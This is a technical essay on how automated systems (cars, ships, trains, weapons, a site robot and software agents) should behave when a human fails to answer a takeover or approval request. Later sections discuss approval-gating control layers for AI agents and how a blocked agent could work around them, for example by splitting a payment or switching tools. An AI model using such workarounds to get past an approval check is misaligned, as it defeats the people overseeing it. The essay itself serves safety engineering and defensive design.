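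If fewer than two criteria show that the driver is available, the car must immediately give a distinctive warning. It must do the same if it can no longer monitor two criteria, for example because a camera has failed or because sunglasses hide the eyes of a driver who is sitting still. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, permission to continue depends on evidence that the driver is available, not on a lack of evidence that the driver is unavailable.

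If the warning lasts for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. It must issue the request without this delay if the driver's seat belt is unfastened or the driver has been out of the seat for more than one second. The system can be switched on only if the driver is available, the self-check has passed, the roads and weather are suitable, and the data recorder is working.

Suppose a driver faints just after the system has registered two signs of availability, and the car uses all the time that the regulation allows before the takeover request. The evidence of availability may take 30 seconds to expire, and the warning may take 15 more. The takeover request then lasts at least ten seconds, and braking from 130 km/h takes nine. With a ten-second request, the car stops after 64 seconds and about 2.1 kilometres. It drives as well as before for most of that distance, so the delay is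 less alarming than it sounds. The danger is greater if the car meets a situation it cannot handle during that minute, because the driver cannot take over.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

A car that keeps its speed of 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) during the minimum wait of ten seconds travels 361 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 163 metres and nine seconds (the distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). In total, the car takes 19 seconds and 524 metres to stop. At the original limit of 60 km/h, it would take about 14 seconds and 201 metres.

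The car can shorten this distance by slowing down while it waits. If it slows steadily from 130 to 80 km/h over the ten seconds, a gentle deceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared, it covers 292 metres while waiting and 62 while braking. The total falls from 524 to about 353 metres. Regulation 157 permits this early slowing but requires it only if the car needs it to operate safely.

The driver also has 19 seconds in all, not just ten, because he or she can still take over during the braking. In the previous section's log-normal model of unhurried drivers, 10 percent of responses take longer than ten seconds, but only about 0.2 percent take longer than 19. Drivers who respond late take over a car that is already braking with its hazard lights on, perhaps halfway through a lane change, so their task is harder than it would have been a few seconds earlier.

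At 130 km/h, a car would reach a lorry's load lying 300 metres ahead in little more than eight seconds, before the ten-second wait ended and the minimum risk manoeuvre could begin. The regulation covers such obstacles through two other duties, which continue during a takeover request. The active system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it may operate, and it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. The ten-second wait therefore limits when the car may stop because nobody has answered, without delaying braking for something in the road.

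### Is there a latest start as well as an earliest one?

Regulation 157 sets deadlines for giving the stronger warning (four seconds) and for turning an availability warning into a takeover request (15 seconds). For the stopping manoeuvre, paragraph 5.4.4.1 sets only an earliest start time. A car that begins to stop after ten seconds complies and, on a literal reading, one that begins after 25 seconds does too.

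The definitions don't supply the missing time limit. The car must start the manoeuvre if the driver fails to take over during the "transition phase", which lasts as long as the takeover request. But the request ends only when the driver switches the system off or the manoeuvre starts, so the definitions are circular. They do at least ensure that an unanswered request can't lapse and leave the car to carry on as before.

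For planned events, the limit is indirect. Suppose the car asks the driver to take over two kilometres before a motorway exit and continues at 130 km/h. It needs 163 metres to stop, so to stop before the exit it must start braking within 1,837 metres, or about 51 seconds after the request. A manufacturer could choose to start braking at any point between ten and 51 seconds. For unexpected events, only general limits apply, such as the duty to keep the car free of unreasonable risk. The approval authority has to judge whether the car meets that duty from the manufacturer's documents and from tests.

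The regulation specifies what a car must do when the driver doesn't respond, but not when it must start, so the regulation alone doesn't make the car's behaviour deterministic. A manufacturer can still make a particular car deterministic by fixing the start time for every case. Drivers who move from one approved car to another can't assume that both will wait equally long, and neither can the drivers behind them.

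A minimum wait makes sense because a car that stopped after three seconds would often stop on a motorway when the driver was about to take over. The regulation could also set a maximum, with exceptions for places such as tunnels and narrow bridges, where a car might do better to drive on for another half a minute before stopping.

Later amendments do not appear to have closed this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the first four supplements to the 2023 text covered data on abandoned lane changes, references to other regulations, electromagnetic interference, and lane changes by heavy vehicles. The fourth, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2025, also changed the wording on the system's status after a start/run cycle. This affects how automation becomes available again, but not how long the car waits. The page also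 lists another supplement, on cars whose systems can operate in several countries, which is due for a vote in March 2027.

### Regulation 171: the same silence under driver assistance

With Level 2 driver assistance, the driver remains responsible throughout, so the car checks for signs that the driver has stopped supervising instead of waiting for an answer to a handover. UN Regulation 171 defines such *disengagement* by the driver as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene.

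The car first prompts the driver to put their hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, depending on which is missing, and then to take direct control. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a complete stop. The outcome is much the same under Regulation 157, but an unresponsive Level 3 driver has failed to take up a task, whereas one at Level 2 has probably been neglecting a task for some time.

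Under UNECE's definitions, a driver-assistance system that is switched on may be in "stand-by", where it controls neither steering nor speed, whether it is within its limits or outside them. A driver who remembers pressing the button and hasn't looked at the display since may believe the car is steering when it isn't. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to provide information that lets drivers supervise the system, but according to its introduction, neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the training material.

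### The rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two broader instruments for automated driving, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both cover Level 3 and above and are not limited to motorways. They share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. Countries that apply a UN Regulation are bound by it and recognise each other's approvals. Inside Global Tech describes a global technical regulation as a non-binding template. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a slightly stronger duty in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Each country is expected to begin the process of adopting some or all of the text, and to give written notice if it finds that it cannot.

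Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month.

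The new rules distinguish automated driving features that rely on a *fallback user*, a person who must take over on request, from features that don't. For the first type, AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a car-security company, describes a restrictive default. The system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, the new term for a safe state. In a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the standards body SAE stresses that both types must aim to stop in a safe place when they leave the conditions they were designed for.

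The drafts take a different approach from Regulation 157, although they sound much like it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on manufacturers' safety management and safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits a regulation that must cover robotaxis, lorries and family cars, because a single time limit would make little sense for all of them. It also means that an outsider cannot tell from the rule alone how long a vehicle will wait.

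The change requests that followed in September 2026 suggest that the adopted text left important parts of the handover unclear. They came from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, and GlobalAutoRegs summarises them. One would require a vehicle to fall back to a mitigated risk condition if it has too little time for a safe handover or cannot complete one it has started. Another would require it to end the handover and fall back once "the time available for transition has expired" and the user is not suitably engaged. A third would add the escalating warnings already in Regulation 157.

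The proposers also point out that the existing text doesn't clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They want to specify that an early notice to the driver, such as "exit in five minutes", does not start the procedure. Without a clear starting point, two engineers could count the same time limit from different moments, which would make the limit useless.

Under one of the same proposals, if a driver asks to take over and then doesn't, the vehicle could return to automated driving without stopping. It would have to tell the driver promptly that the handover had ended and why. This fallback is permissive, but it is reasonable because the automation hadn't reached a limit and the notice keeps the fallback from being hidden.

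None of these requests is law. A new working group begins considering them in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. The official guidance on the regulation is also still a draft and may be adopted in March 2027.

Rules for remote assistance are at an even earlier stage. An October 2026 paper from the United Kingdom, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, proposed that countries first agree on names for the different kinds of remote support. They might then develop requirements for how a vehicle should behave when expected support does not arrive. The international rules have no settled procedure for that situation yet.

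The rules also leave open what counts as a safe stop. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle in a mitigated risk condition should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records SAE's observation that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place, and that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches its mitigated risk condition in one. Regulators will therefore receive reports of vehicles that failed to stop as required, but may not receive reports of those that stopped somewhere dangerous.

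As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027 on possible chapters, including ones on remote assistance and the design of controls and displays.

### Ships: waking more people

The International Maritime Organization's resolution MSC.128(75), from 2002, sets the standard for the bridge navigational watch alarm. The alarm exists because an officer alone on the bridge at night may fall asleep or collapse while the autopilot holds the course. The officer has to press a reset button, or show some other sign of activity, every three to 12 minutes, depending on the setting.

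If the interval passes without a reset, a light flashes on the bridge. After 15 seconds without a reset, an alarm sounds there, and after another 15 seconds one sounds in the cabin of the captain or a back-up officer. If nobody resets the system within a further 90 seconds, the alarm reaches other crew members who could take action. On larger ships this last delay may be up to three minutes, to give the captain time to reach the bridge. Ships that carry no passengers may alert everyone at once.

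The standard does not require the ship to change course or speed if nobody answers. With the longest interval, the captain's alarm sounds twelve and a half minutes after the last reset. If the captain then needs 2.9 minutes, the average emergency estimate in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, the ship will have sailed for more than 15 minutes without an effective lookout. At 18 knots, it covers about 4.6 nautical miles in that time.

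This can be acceptable on the open ocean, where a ship may have hours before it meets anything, but it is much less so near a coast. Even there, an automatic stop would not reliably be safer, because a ship takes a long time to lose speed and then drifts with the wind and current. The standard relies on finding another person because there is usually somebody else on board, which is rarely true of a car.

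The officer can reset the alarm only from places on the bridge that allow a proper lookout, and holding the button down does not postpone the alarm. The weakest point is the switch that selects the operating mode. The 2002 standard includes a manual "off" and an automatic mode that turns the alarm on only when the autopilot is steering. Later rules under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, require the alarm to be on whenever the ship is at sea, so in 2014 the organisation issued guidance against using the automatic mode. The 2002 standard restricts the mode selector to the captain, so a captain who turns the alarm off also removes the safeguard against falling asleep on his or her own watch.

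### Trains: braking when the driver stops acting

Older trains had a dead man's handle, which applied the brakes when the driver let go. It did not detect a driver who fell asleep or died with a hand still on it. A vigilance device instead requires the driver to act at intervals.

The European Union's technical specification for locomotives and passenger trains, Regulation 1302/2014, requires a moving train to warn the driver and then brake if the driver takes no recognised action for a set time. The railway company chooses that time, between 5 and 60 seconds. Holding a pedal down for more than 60 seconds with no other action counts as inactivity, which closes the loophole in the old handle. If the train applies its normal brakes and they do not take effect, it must then apply the emergency brake. None of the other rules here states so directly what must happen when the fallback itself fails.

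For US freight trains, the Federal Railroad Administration's rule on alerters sets the number of seconds between checks on the driver at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, plus or minus ten seconds. That is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in either case, so the formula in effect limits how far an unattended train can run before the warning. Moving the throttle or sounding the horn can reset the timer, so a driver who is busy driving may seldom need to press the button. If the timer runs out and the driver doesn't respond to the warning light and sound, the device brakes the train to a stop.

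Railways can make stopping the standard response because signals are supposed to keep other trains out of the occupied section of track, a protection that cars on a motorway don't have.

A vigilance device that requires repeated actions is good at detecting when a driver has stopped acting, but it often misses a driver who acts without paying attention. A drowsy driver can learn to press a pedal at the right moment without looking at the track, just as Bainbridge's operators could copy down readings without taking them in.

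### Weapons: no new target without an operator

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. A weapon that can't do so must terminate the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. The original 2012 version mentioned only the time.

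The directive sets no time limit in seconds, and a single limit could hardly suit both a missile interceptor and a weapon that searches an area for an hour. If a weapon asks for input and receives none, it may not continue, so silence means "no", as it does at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But the rule offers two responses and does not specify which to use or how long a weapon should wait for input, so the designer has to decide both.

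The 2012 version also had a clause on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. These weapons attack only targets an operator has selected. If the link degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and attack new targets by itself. (A drone's lost-link procedure is separate and determines where the aircraft flies.) The clause did not withdraw permission for targets the operator had already selected. If a civilian bus pulled up beside such a target after the link had failed, the operator could no longer call off the attack, and the earlier permission would still stand.

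The directive is more permissive when there is too little time to ask. It does not require its special senior-level review for certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The reasoning is the same as for the aircraft that pulls up by itself.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Waiting time | Escalation | Final state | How normal operation resumes |
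|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, Level 3 cars | System limit, failure or unavailable driver | At least 10 s; none after a severe failure | Stronger warning with vibration within 4 s | Stopped, hazard lights on, system off | Driver moves the car manually; automation returns only after a new run cycle |
| Regulation 171, driver assistance | Hands or eyes not on the driving task | Depends on the type of disengagement | Request for hands or eyes, then for direct control | Complete stop | Driver resumes driving |
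| Regulation 185, features with a fallback user (not yet in force) | System needs the user to take over | "Time available for transition" in the proposed amendments | Stronger warnings proposed | Mitigated risk condition, normally a full stop | Reactivation still under discussion |
| Ship's bridge watch alarm | No reset by the officer | 3 to 12 minutes | Light, bridge alarm, captain or back-up officer, other crew | Ship sails on with alarms sounding | One reset on the bridge |
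| EU train vigilance function | No action, or one action held for over 60 s | 5 to 60 s | Warning in the cab | Train brakes to a stop | Driver resets the device under the railway's rules |
| US locomotive alerter | No change in the monitored controls | 2,400 ÷ speed in mph, in seconds | Light, then sound | Train brakes to a stop | Driver resets the device under the railway's rules |
| Directive 3000.09 | Attack cannot finish within the intended time and area | Not fixed | Request for operator input is one option | Attack ends or does not continue | New operator input |

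The ship's alarm is the only one of these that never acts on the machine itself. If everybody on board is incapacitated, or the crew has switched the alarm off, the ship carries on until it runs aground or somebody outside intervenes. This fallback is permissive, but the people responsible know about it, and the noise makes it obvious to anyone awake on board. It is not obvious to other ships, because the standard does not require the alarm to transmit anything beyond the vessel. By contrast, a Level 3 car that stops for an unresponsive driver has to switch on its hazard lights.

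The US locomotive formula halves the waiting time when the speed doubles, whereas Regulation 157 sets the same ten-second minimum at every speed. In ten seconds, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. A fixed minimum suits the driver, because higher speed does not make a driver wake up sooner.

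## What must a specification say about blocked actions and escalation?

Rules such as Regulation 157 leave some decisions to engineers, for example the latest moment at which a car with an unresponsive driver must begin to stop. Before anybody writes the software, engineers record these decisions in a specification, which sets out how the machine must behave. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) attributes most accidents involving computers to omissions and other flaws in requirements rather than to coding errors. An omission can easily become a permissive fallback, because software will do something when an unplanned event occurs, whether or not anybody chose that response.

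### Tests for gaps and conflicts

*Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) defined criteria for finding errors in specifications. It describes software as a state machine, which is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them when events occur. The original 26 criteria have since grown to about 60. Engineers have turned them into checklists for radar systems, a Japanese space-station module and medical devices. They told Leveson that the criteria help find important flaws but are hard to apply as checklists.

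Three of the criteria deal directly with unexpected and missing answers. In Leveson's later wording, every state must have a defined behaviour for every possible input and for the case where no input arrives for a given period. The conditions for leaving a state, joined by "or", must also form a tautology, meaning that at least one of them is always true.

Another criterion rules out conflicting responses. Atherton's (2005) thesis on aircraft engine control, *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability*, states it as "only one exit transition possible at any given time". *Where may formulae come from?*, a University of Washington lecture slide, attributes the same requirement to Jaffe and Leveson's group.

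Passing the tautology test proves little by itself. The approval code in the invented electricity supplier example would pass, because every reply either contains a refusal or does not, yet an empty reply led to the deletion. Jaffe and Leveson (1989) concede in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* that as few as two requirements can pass the test.

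The test becomes useful once engineers write down what they assume about a good answer. Suppose a valid approval must name the request, come from the duty engineer and arrive within ten minutes. Under the tautology, the engineers must also provide for answers that name no request, come from somebody else, arrive late or never arrive.

Atherton applied the criteria to a real failure. During tests on an aircraft, the two computers that controlled a turbofan engine powered up at different moments and then commanded maximum fuel flow during an engine start. A brief fireball appeared at the back of the engine, and the fuel shutoff valve failed to close when the pilots commanded a shutdown. One condition for entering a ground-test mode was that the engine's core was not turning, but the specification defined no response if the core was already turning. Atherton found about seven errors in the requirements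 for that part of the software. Only two were new; earlier testing had missed the others, mostly because other factors masked them.

### What it means to block an action

A specification must say that when an action is blocked, the system may not carry it out, retry it in another form, or substitute a different action with the same effect. Requiring the action to wait for permission is not enough, because a system can leave that exact action undone and still bring about the result. The system must also record the reason for the block, and the specification must list what may continue in the meantime.

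An agent blocked from paying a $10,000 invoice could pay it in two halves, and a robot blocked from using the north gate could try the south gate. Software can catch some workarounds. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer for software agents that rewrites each proposed action in a standard form before deciding on it. In the paper's example, three versions of an email request reduce to the same form, even though one has its fields in a different order and another has a trailing space and an empty extra field. But the standard form includes the name of the tool, so the same message sent through a chat program would presumably count as a new action. Engineers therefore need to define the block by its effect ("no customer record becomes unrecoverable") as well as by the command.

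The record must distinguish a refusal from a timeout, a lost connection and an unreadable answer, since each needs a different repair. It should also include the inputs the system discards. Jaffe and Leveson cite the hole in the ozone layer, which scientists missed for six years because a computer program treated such extreme readings as errors and suppressed them.

If a specification doesn't list what may continue while an action is blocked, one programmer may freeze the whole machine, including its warning lights, and another may let it go on to later steps that depend on the blocked action. Leveson's specification language reduces such oversights with a form for each output, which has fields such as the output's deadline and the command that reverses it. The engineer must fill in each field or mark it as not applicable, so a reviewer can tell whether the engineer left something out on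 purpose or overlooked it.

### Escalation as a finite ladder

Each step of an escalation needs a named recipient, a deadline and an event that starts the timer. The last step must be a state that the system can enter and hold without a reply from anyone.

Jaffe and Leveson point out that a rule such as "if there is no answer for ten seconds, raise the alarm" does not specify when the ten seconds begin. One programmer may count from when the machine sends its request, and another from when it last received any message. Jaffe and Leveson allow for several waiting periods in a row, during which the software tries different ways of dealing with the silence. Eventually the system must assume a malfunction, after which further silence makes no difference.

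"The control room" is a poor choice of recipient for an escalation because each person there may assume somebody else will answer. Engineers also need to check that the recipients are independent. If one person covers both posts during lunch, or both operators depend on the same radio link, a two-step escalation effectively has only one step.

An escalation procedure that works for one request may fail when 20 machines escalate to the same supervisor in the same minute. Jaffe and Leveson therefore require a stated limit on the load and a defined response when the load exceeds it. They report that an Australian bank had no such requirement. When its central computer could not keep up, the cash machines paid out even when accounts held too little money. The bank reportedly lost a great deal, whereas the overload alone would only have annoyed customers.

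### A site robot asks to enter an occupied area

In another invented example, a delivery robot on a building site needs to cross a bay where people are working. It stops at a painted line and sends a numbered request to operator A, who can see the bay on a camera and talk to the workers by radio. If A does not answer within 20 seconds, the request passes to operator B, who also has 20 seconds. If B does not answer either, the request expires and the robot stays behind the line with its brakes on and its warning light lit.

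An approval is valid only if it includes the current request number, comes from the operator whose turn it is, and arrives before that operator's deadline. It lasts five seconds. Within that time, the robot must check with its laser scanner that the path is clear and then cross the line; otherwise, the robot holds.

| Event | Waiting for A | Waiting for B | Approved | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
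| Robot restarts | Hold | Hold | Hold | Stay in Hold |
| Link lost for 2 s | Hold | Hold | Hold | Stay in Hold |
| Refusal from A or B, even if late | Hold | Hold | Hold | Stay in Hold |
| Timeout | After 20 s, ask B | After 20 s, Hold | After 5 s, Hold | Stay in Hold; remind the site manager every 10 minutes |
| Malformed answer | Discard; timer runs on | Discard; timer runs on | Hold | Discard |
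| Invalid approval (late, early, wrong person or old number) | Discard; timer runs on | Discard; timer runs on | Discard; timer runs on | Discard |
| Valid approval | Approved | Approved | Cannot occur, as it is no operator's turn | Cannot occur, as no request is open |
| Path check | Do not run | Do not run | Enter if clear; otherwise Hold | Do not run |
| Resume order from the site manager | Discard | Discard | Discard | Send A a new request |

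The robot logs every event and tells the sender when it discards an answer. If two events coincide, it handles the one in the higher row first, then handles the other in the resulting state. The table covers only the time between the request and the line. Driving elsewhere on the site and crossing the bay need their own tables, because a robot that loses its link halfway across the bay might block the workers' way out if it stopped.

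A refusal ends the request instead of passing it to B. Otherwise, a second operator who knew less could approve what the first had refused. A refusal still counts if it arrives late, unlike an approval. This follows a principle in Jaffe and Leveson's paper that losing an input should be able to prevent a dangerous output but should not prevent a return to safety. Their example is "No input received from proper authority, no weapons launch!" The robot needs an operator, a working link and a clear scan before it can enter, but it can hold using only its own timer and brakes. A careful designer would add a second timer in case the first fails.

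An unreadable answer might have been a refusal. If it arrives while the robot is still waiting for an answer, the sender learns that it did not get through and can send it again. If the robot already has an approval, it holds, because it could cross the line before the second attempt arrives.

A restart leads to Hold because conditions may have changed while the robot was off. Jaffe and Leveson describe a chemical reactor whose computer was counting the turns of a metering pump when engineers shut the computer down to modify its software. After the restart, the computer resumed the count where it had stopped, and the pump fed too much into the reactor. Leveson recommends setting the software's model of the outside world to "unknown" after a restart, which forces the software to observe the world again.

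### One permissive row

Suppose the site's radio drops out several times a day and, to avoid the delays, a programmer changes the second row so that the robot follows the last answer it received when the link fails. At 14:00, A approves request 17 and the robot crosses the bay. At 14:30, the robot sends request 18 and loses the link three seconds later. The last answer in its memory is the approval from 14:00, so it moves to "Approved". A worker is kneeling behind a stack of boards that blocks the scanner's view, so the robot detects a clear path and enters.

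Every cell in the changed table still has exactly one response, so the table passes the tests for completeness and determinism. The log also contains an approval. The changed row is never used in a demonstration with good reception. If the robot makes 50 requests a day and the link fails during one wait in 500, the row is used about once every ten days.

The engine software that Atherton studied had a similar rule. When a pressure signal went out of range in one computer, the software replaced it with the "last good value" and passed that value to the other computer, which did not account for its age.

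### Properties to check

A table with a permissive cell can still pass every test of its form, so engineers also have to write down what must never happen and what must always happen. They then check every possible sequence of events against these conditions. In the table below, r is a request, t and u are times, and the arrow means "implies".

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| No entry without a valid, unexpired approval | Robot enters under r at t → a valid approval of r arrived at some u, with 0 ≤ t − u < 5 s, and no refusal arrived between u and t |
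| Bounded waiting | Robot sends r at t → by t + 45 s it has entered or is in Hold |
| Exactly one holder of control | At every t, exactly one of A, B, the robot and the site manager can move the robot a step closer to entry |
| A late answer cannot revive a request | r has expired at t → robot never enters under r after t |
| Leaving Hold needs a fresh, deliberate act | Robot leaves a hold → the site manager ordered it to resume after that hold began |

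The changed link row violates the first condition, because the robot enters under request 18 without an approval of request 18. The original table satisfies the condition, because only one cell leads to entry and the robot can reach that cell only through a valid approval from A or B. An engineer can check this table's 36 cells by hand. For larger tables, engineers use a model checker, a program that works through the sequences of events automatically.

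The 45-second limit is the sum of the two operators' deadlines and the five seconds that an approval lasts. It holds only because discarded messages do not restart a timer. If they did, a faulty console that sent garbage every ten seconds could keep the robot waiting forever.

A has control first, then B, then briefly the robot once it has an approval. During a hold, the site manager has control. Those not in control may still stop the robot, but they cannot let it in.

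A robot that refused every job and always held would satisfy all five conditions, so engineers must also check that entry is possible. If a system can never produce a particular output from some state, Jaffe and Leveson treat this as a possible sign of an omission, although it is sometimes intended.

Systems differ in how they leave a safe state. In one engine controller that Atherton examined, a fault stayed in force until the pilot pressed a reset button. Some others clear a fault automatically after a period with no further sign of it, which is convenient when a connection comes and goes. But Jaffe and Leveson warn that a system that returns to normal too quickly may switch back and forth between two states, and they recommend a minimum delay.

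When people are working beyond the line, an order from the site manager is the better choice because it gives somebody a reason to find out why nobody answered. The order must include the number of the current hold. Otherwise, an order sent during one hold and delayed in the network could release the robot from the next. A valid order only lets the robot request entry again, and an operator must still approve the request.

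### Answers at the deadline and clocks that disagree

Suppose A presses "approve" 19.95 seconds after the request, and the message takes a tenth of a second to arrive. The robot uses the arrival time on its own timer, so the approval is late. An approval that arrives at exactly 20 seconds is also late, because the timeout is in a higher row. A pressed the button in time, so the rejection looks like a fault to A. The console should disable the button one second before the timeout and show whether the robot accepted the answer.

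A computer always needs a short time to react, and an input that arrives during that interval is too late to change the output. Jaffe and Leveson call this interval latency. They want the specification to state how long it may be and, where necessary, what to do about an input that arrives within it. Little can go wrong in the robot's case, because it responds to A's silence by asking B. If the robot instead entered unless an operator vetoed it, it would already be moving when a veto arrived a tenth of a second late.

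A deadline is also ambiguous unless the specification states which clock measures it. Suppose A's console stamps each approval with an expiry time five seconds ahead. If the robot's clock is four seconds slow, the robot will accept approvals that are almost nine seconds old. If its clock is six seconds fast, it will reject every approval as expired.

The robot avoids the problem by never comparing clocks. It starts its own timer when it sends the request, and it matches the answer to the request by number. Jaffe and Leveson recommend such a matching field to show that an input is a response to a particular output and not a coincidence. If two machines have to compare clocks, engineers should subtract the largest possible error from the lifetime of the approval. If the clocks may differ by one second, the five-second lifetime becomes four seconds. If nobody knows how large the error could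 be, the robot should hold.

Measuring from arrival also has a weakness, because it doesn't count the time an approval spends in transit. If A approves one second after the request and a congested network delivers the answer 18 seconds later, the approval is still valid. The robot could then enter almost 23 seconds after A pressed the button, and by then a worker could have walked the length of the bay.

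### When the situation changes after approval

During a test on a B-1A bomber, someone in the cockpit pressed the switch to close the weapons-bay door while a mechanical block held it open. When maintenance workers removed the block several hours later, the door unexpectedly closed. Jaffe and Leveson report that engineers fixed the fault by putting a time limit on all commands. Leveson applies the same idea to incoming data. In her example of an altitude switch, a reading becomes "obsolete" if no new one arrives for two seconds, so the software cannot mistake it for a current one.

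A time limit shortens the gap between decision and action but does not close it. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers seven metres in the five seconds that the robot's approval lasts. If the path check comes a tenth of a second before the robot moves, the person can cover only 14 centimetres in that time.

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, argues that extra checks can never completely close the gap between allowing an action and carrying it out. In the paper's running example, a software agent asks to write to a file. The policy program finds the file unlocked and allows the write. Another agent then locks the file, but the first agent writes to it anyway because it already has permission. A second check just before the write only moves the gap, since the other agent could lock the file between that check and the write. Fernandez's solution is to combine the decision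 and the action into one atomic step, so that nothing else can happen between them.

Fernandez proves the claim for an abstract model of such systems. The model assumes that outside events can occur at any point in the gap between a decision and the action, that the system cannot prevent or delay them, and that at least one of them leads to a state in which an action is not permissible. The proof places an event of that last kind in the gap. An atomic system cannot fail in this way because, by definition, it has no gap.

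The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of its definitions. One of its assumptions is also too weak. It allows the action that the system permits to differ from the action that becomes impermissible, in which case a system with separate steps might never go wrong. The file example and most practical cases meet the stronger condition that the proof needs.

Fernandez's result on escalation matters more for handovers. When a system refers a decision to a person, it still needs an atomic step, but that step now happens when the person's answer takes effect. The system must check the current state again and act in the same step, because the state may have changed since it asked for approval. The definition of escalation includes no timeout, so a request stays pending until a supervisor allows or refuses it. An answer to a request that is no longer pending is a "protocol error" with no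 defined response. By the criteria of Jaffe and colleagues, the missing timeout and the undefined response are both omissions.

Many widely used products cannot, by Fernandez's test, guarantee that an action is still permissible when it happens. They include AWS IAM, which controls access to Amazon's cloud services, and Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy program. Both decide whether to allow an action separately from the system that carries it out. Fernandez classes the Agent Control Protocol, from the same series of papers, as atomic because it issues and uses up a single-use token in one step. Fernandez only asserts here that the protocol works this way and refers to a companion paper for the details.

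A robot cannot cross a bay in one atomic step, because the crossing may take half a minute and a database transaction cannot stop a worker from stepping forward during that time. Engineers can keep people out with a gate that stays locked until the robot has left, much as railway signals keep other trains out of an occupied section. They can also have the robot scan continuously and stop whenever something enters its path. Fernandez accepts that systems with separate steps can still make a violation unlikely. The difference between seven metres and 14 centimetres matters a great deal to a worker near the line, even though neither is zero.

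Faramesh, Fatmi's control layer, ties each approval to the standard form of the action, the policy version in force, and a digest of the system's state (a short code that changes when the state does). Approvals also expire. The *executor*, the program that carries out actions, accepts an action only with a matching approval. If the approval process fails, Faramesh denies or defers the action, as it did in all 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop. But a deferred action is still pending, so engineers need to know which response applies and what finally happens to a deferred action if nobody answers.

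Fatmi describes the architecture as giving a "formal guarantee", but the test results are measurements, not proofs. They come from a single process on one Apple M1, with an executor that Fatmi set up to reject unapproved actions. The results are encouraging within those limits. When 64 workers sent a million copies of one request, no action ran twice. All 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy failed.

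Fatmi reports "coverage" of 0.9993 for normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can bypass Faramesh. Fatmi measures coverage by counting the actions that ran without a valid approval, so taken literally, the figure means that seven attempts in 10,000 did so. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests, so the measure may include attempts that Faramesh blocked, but then it does not match its definition.

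The tests covered five kinds of bypass attempt, but none involved a change of state between the executor's last check and the action, which is the gap Fernandez describes. Faramesh records each decision in an atomic step, but that does not close the gap if the action happens in another system, such as a payment service.

The protection against duplicates could also cause Faramesh to treat a new request as a repeat of an old one, unless requests carry something like the robot's request number. In Fatmi's example, the standard form of an email contains only the tool, recipient, subject and text, so an identical email sent the next day would have the same form.

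### What determinism does not give

Engineers can test a deterministic system thoroughly and investigators can replay an incident, but the system may also be wrong in the same way every time. Jaffe and Leveson mention an aircraft whose computer released weapons and empty fuel tanks in a balanced order to keep the plane level. It did this even when the plane was upside down, so the bomb or tank dented the wing and rolled off. Another computer raised the landing gear on a test pilot's command while the aircraft was standing on the runway.

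Jaffe and Leveson distinguish internal from external completeness. A specification is internally complete if it answers the questions that its own contents raise. It is externally complete if those contents suit the job, which can be judged only with knowledge of the site, the people and the hazards. For example, checking the robot's table could not reveal that the painted line runs in front of a fire exit, where holding is the wrong response.

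A tidy table may make an omission harder to notice. Leveson cites experiments in which people who worked from an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people who had no description. In one experiment with diagrams of possible faults, even experts overlooked what the diagrams left out.

The people who answer requests are not deterministic either. The robot always passes its request to B after 20 seconds, but B may be away from the desk, look at the wrong camera or approve out of habit. The same request could lead to a crossing one afternoon and a hold the next, even though the software works correctly both times. The conditions in the property list guarantee that the robot has a valid approval when it enters, but the operator may have been wrong to give it.

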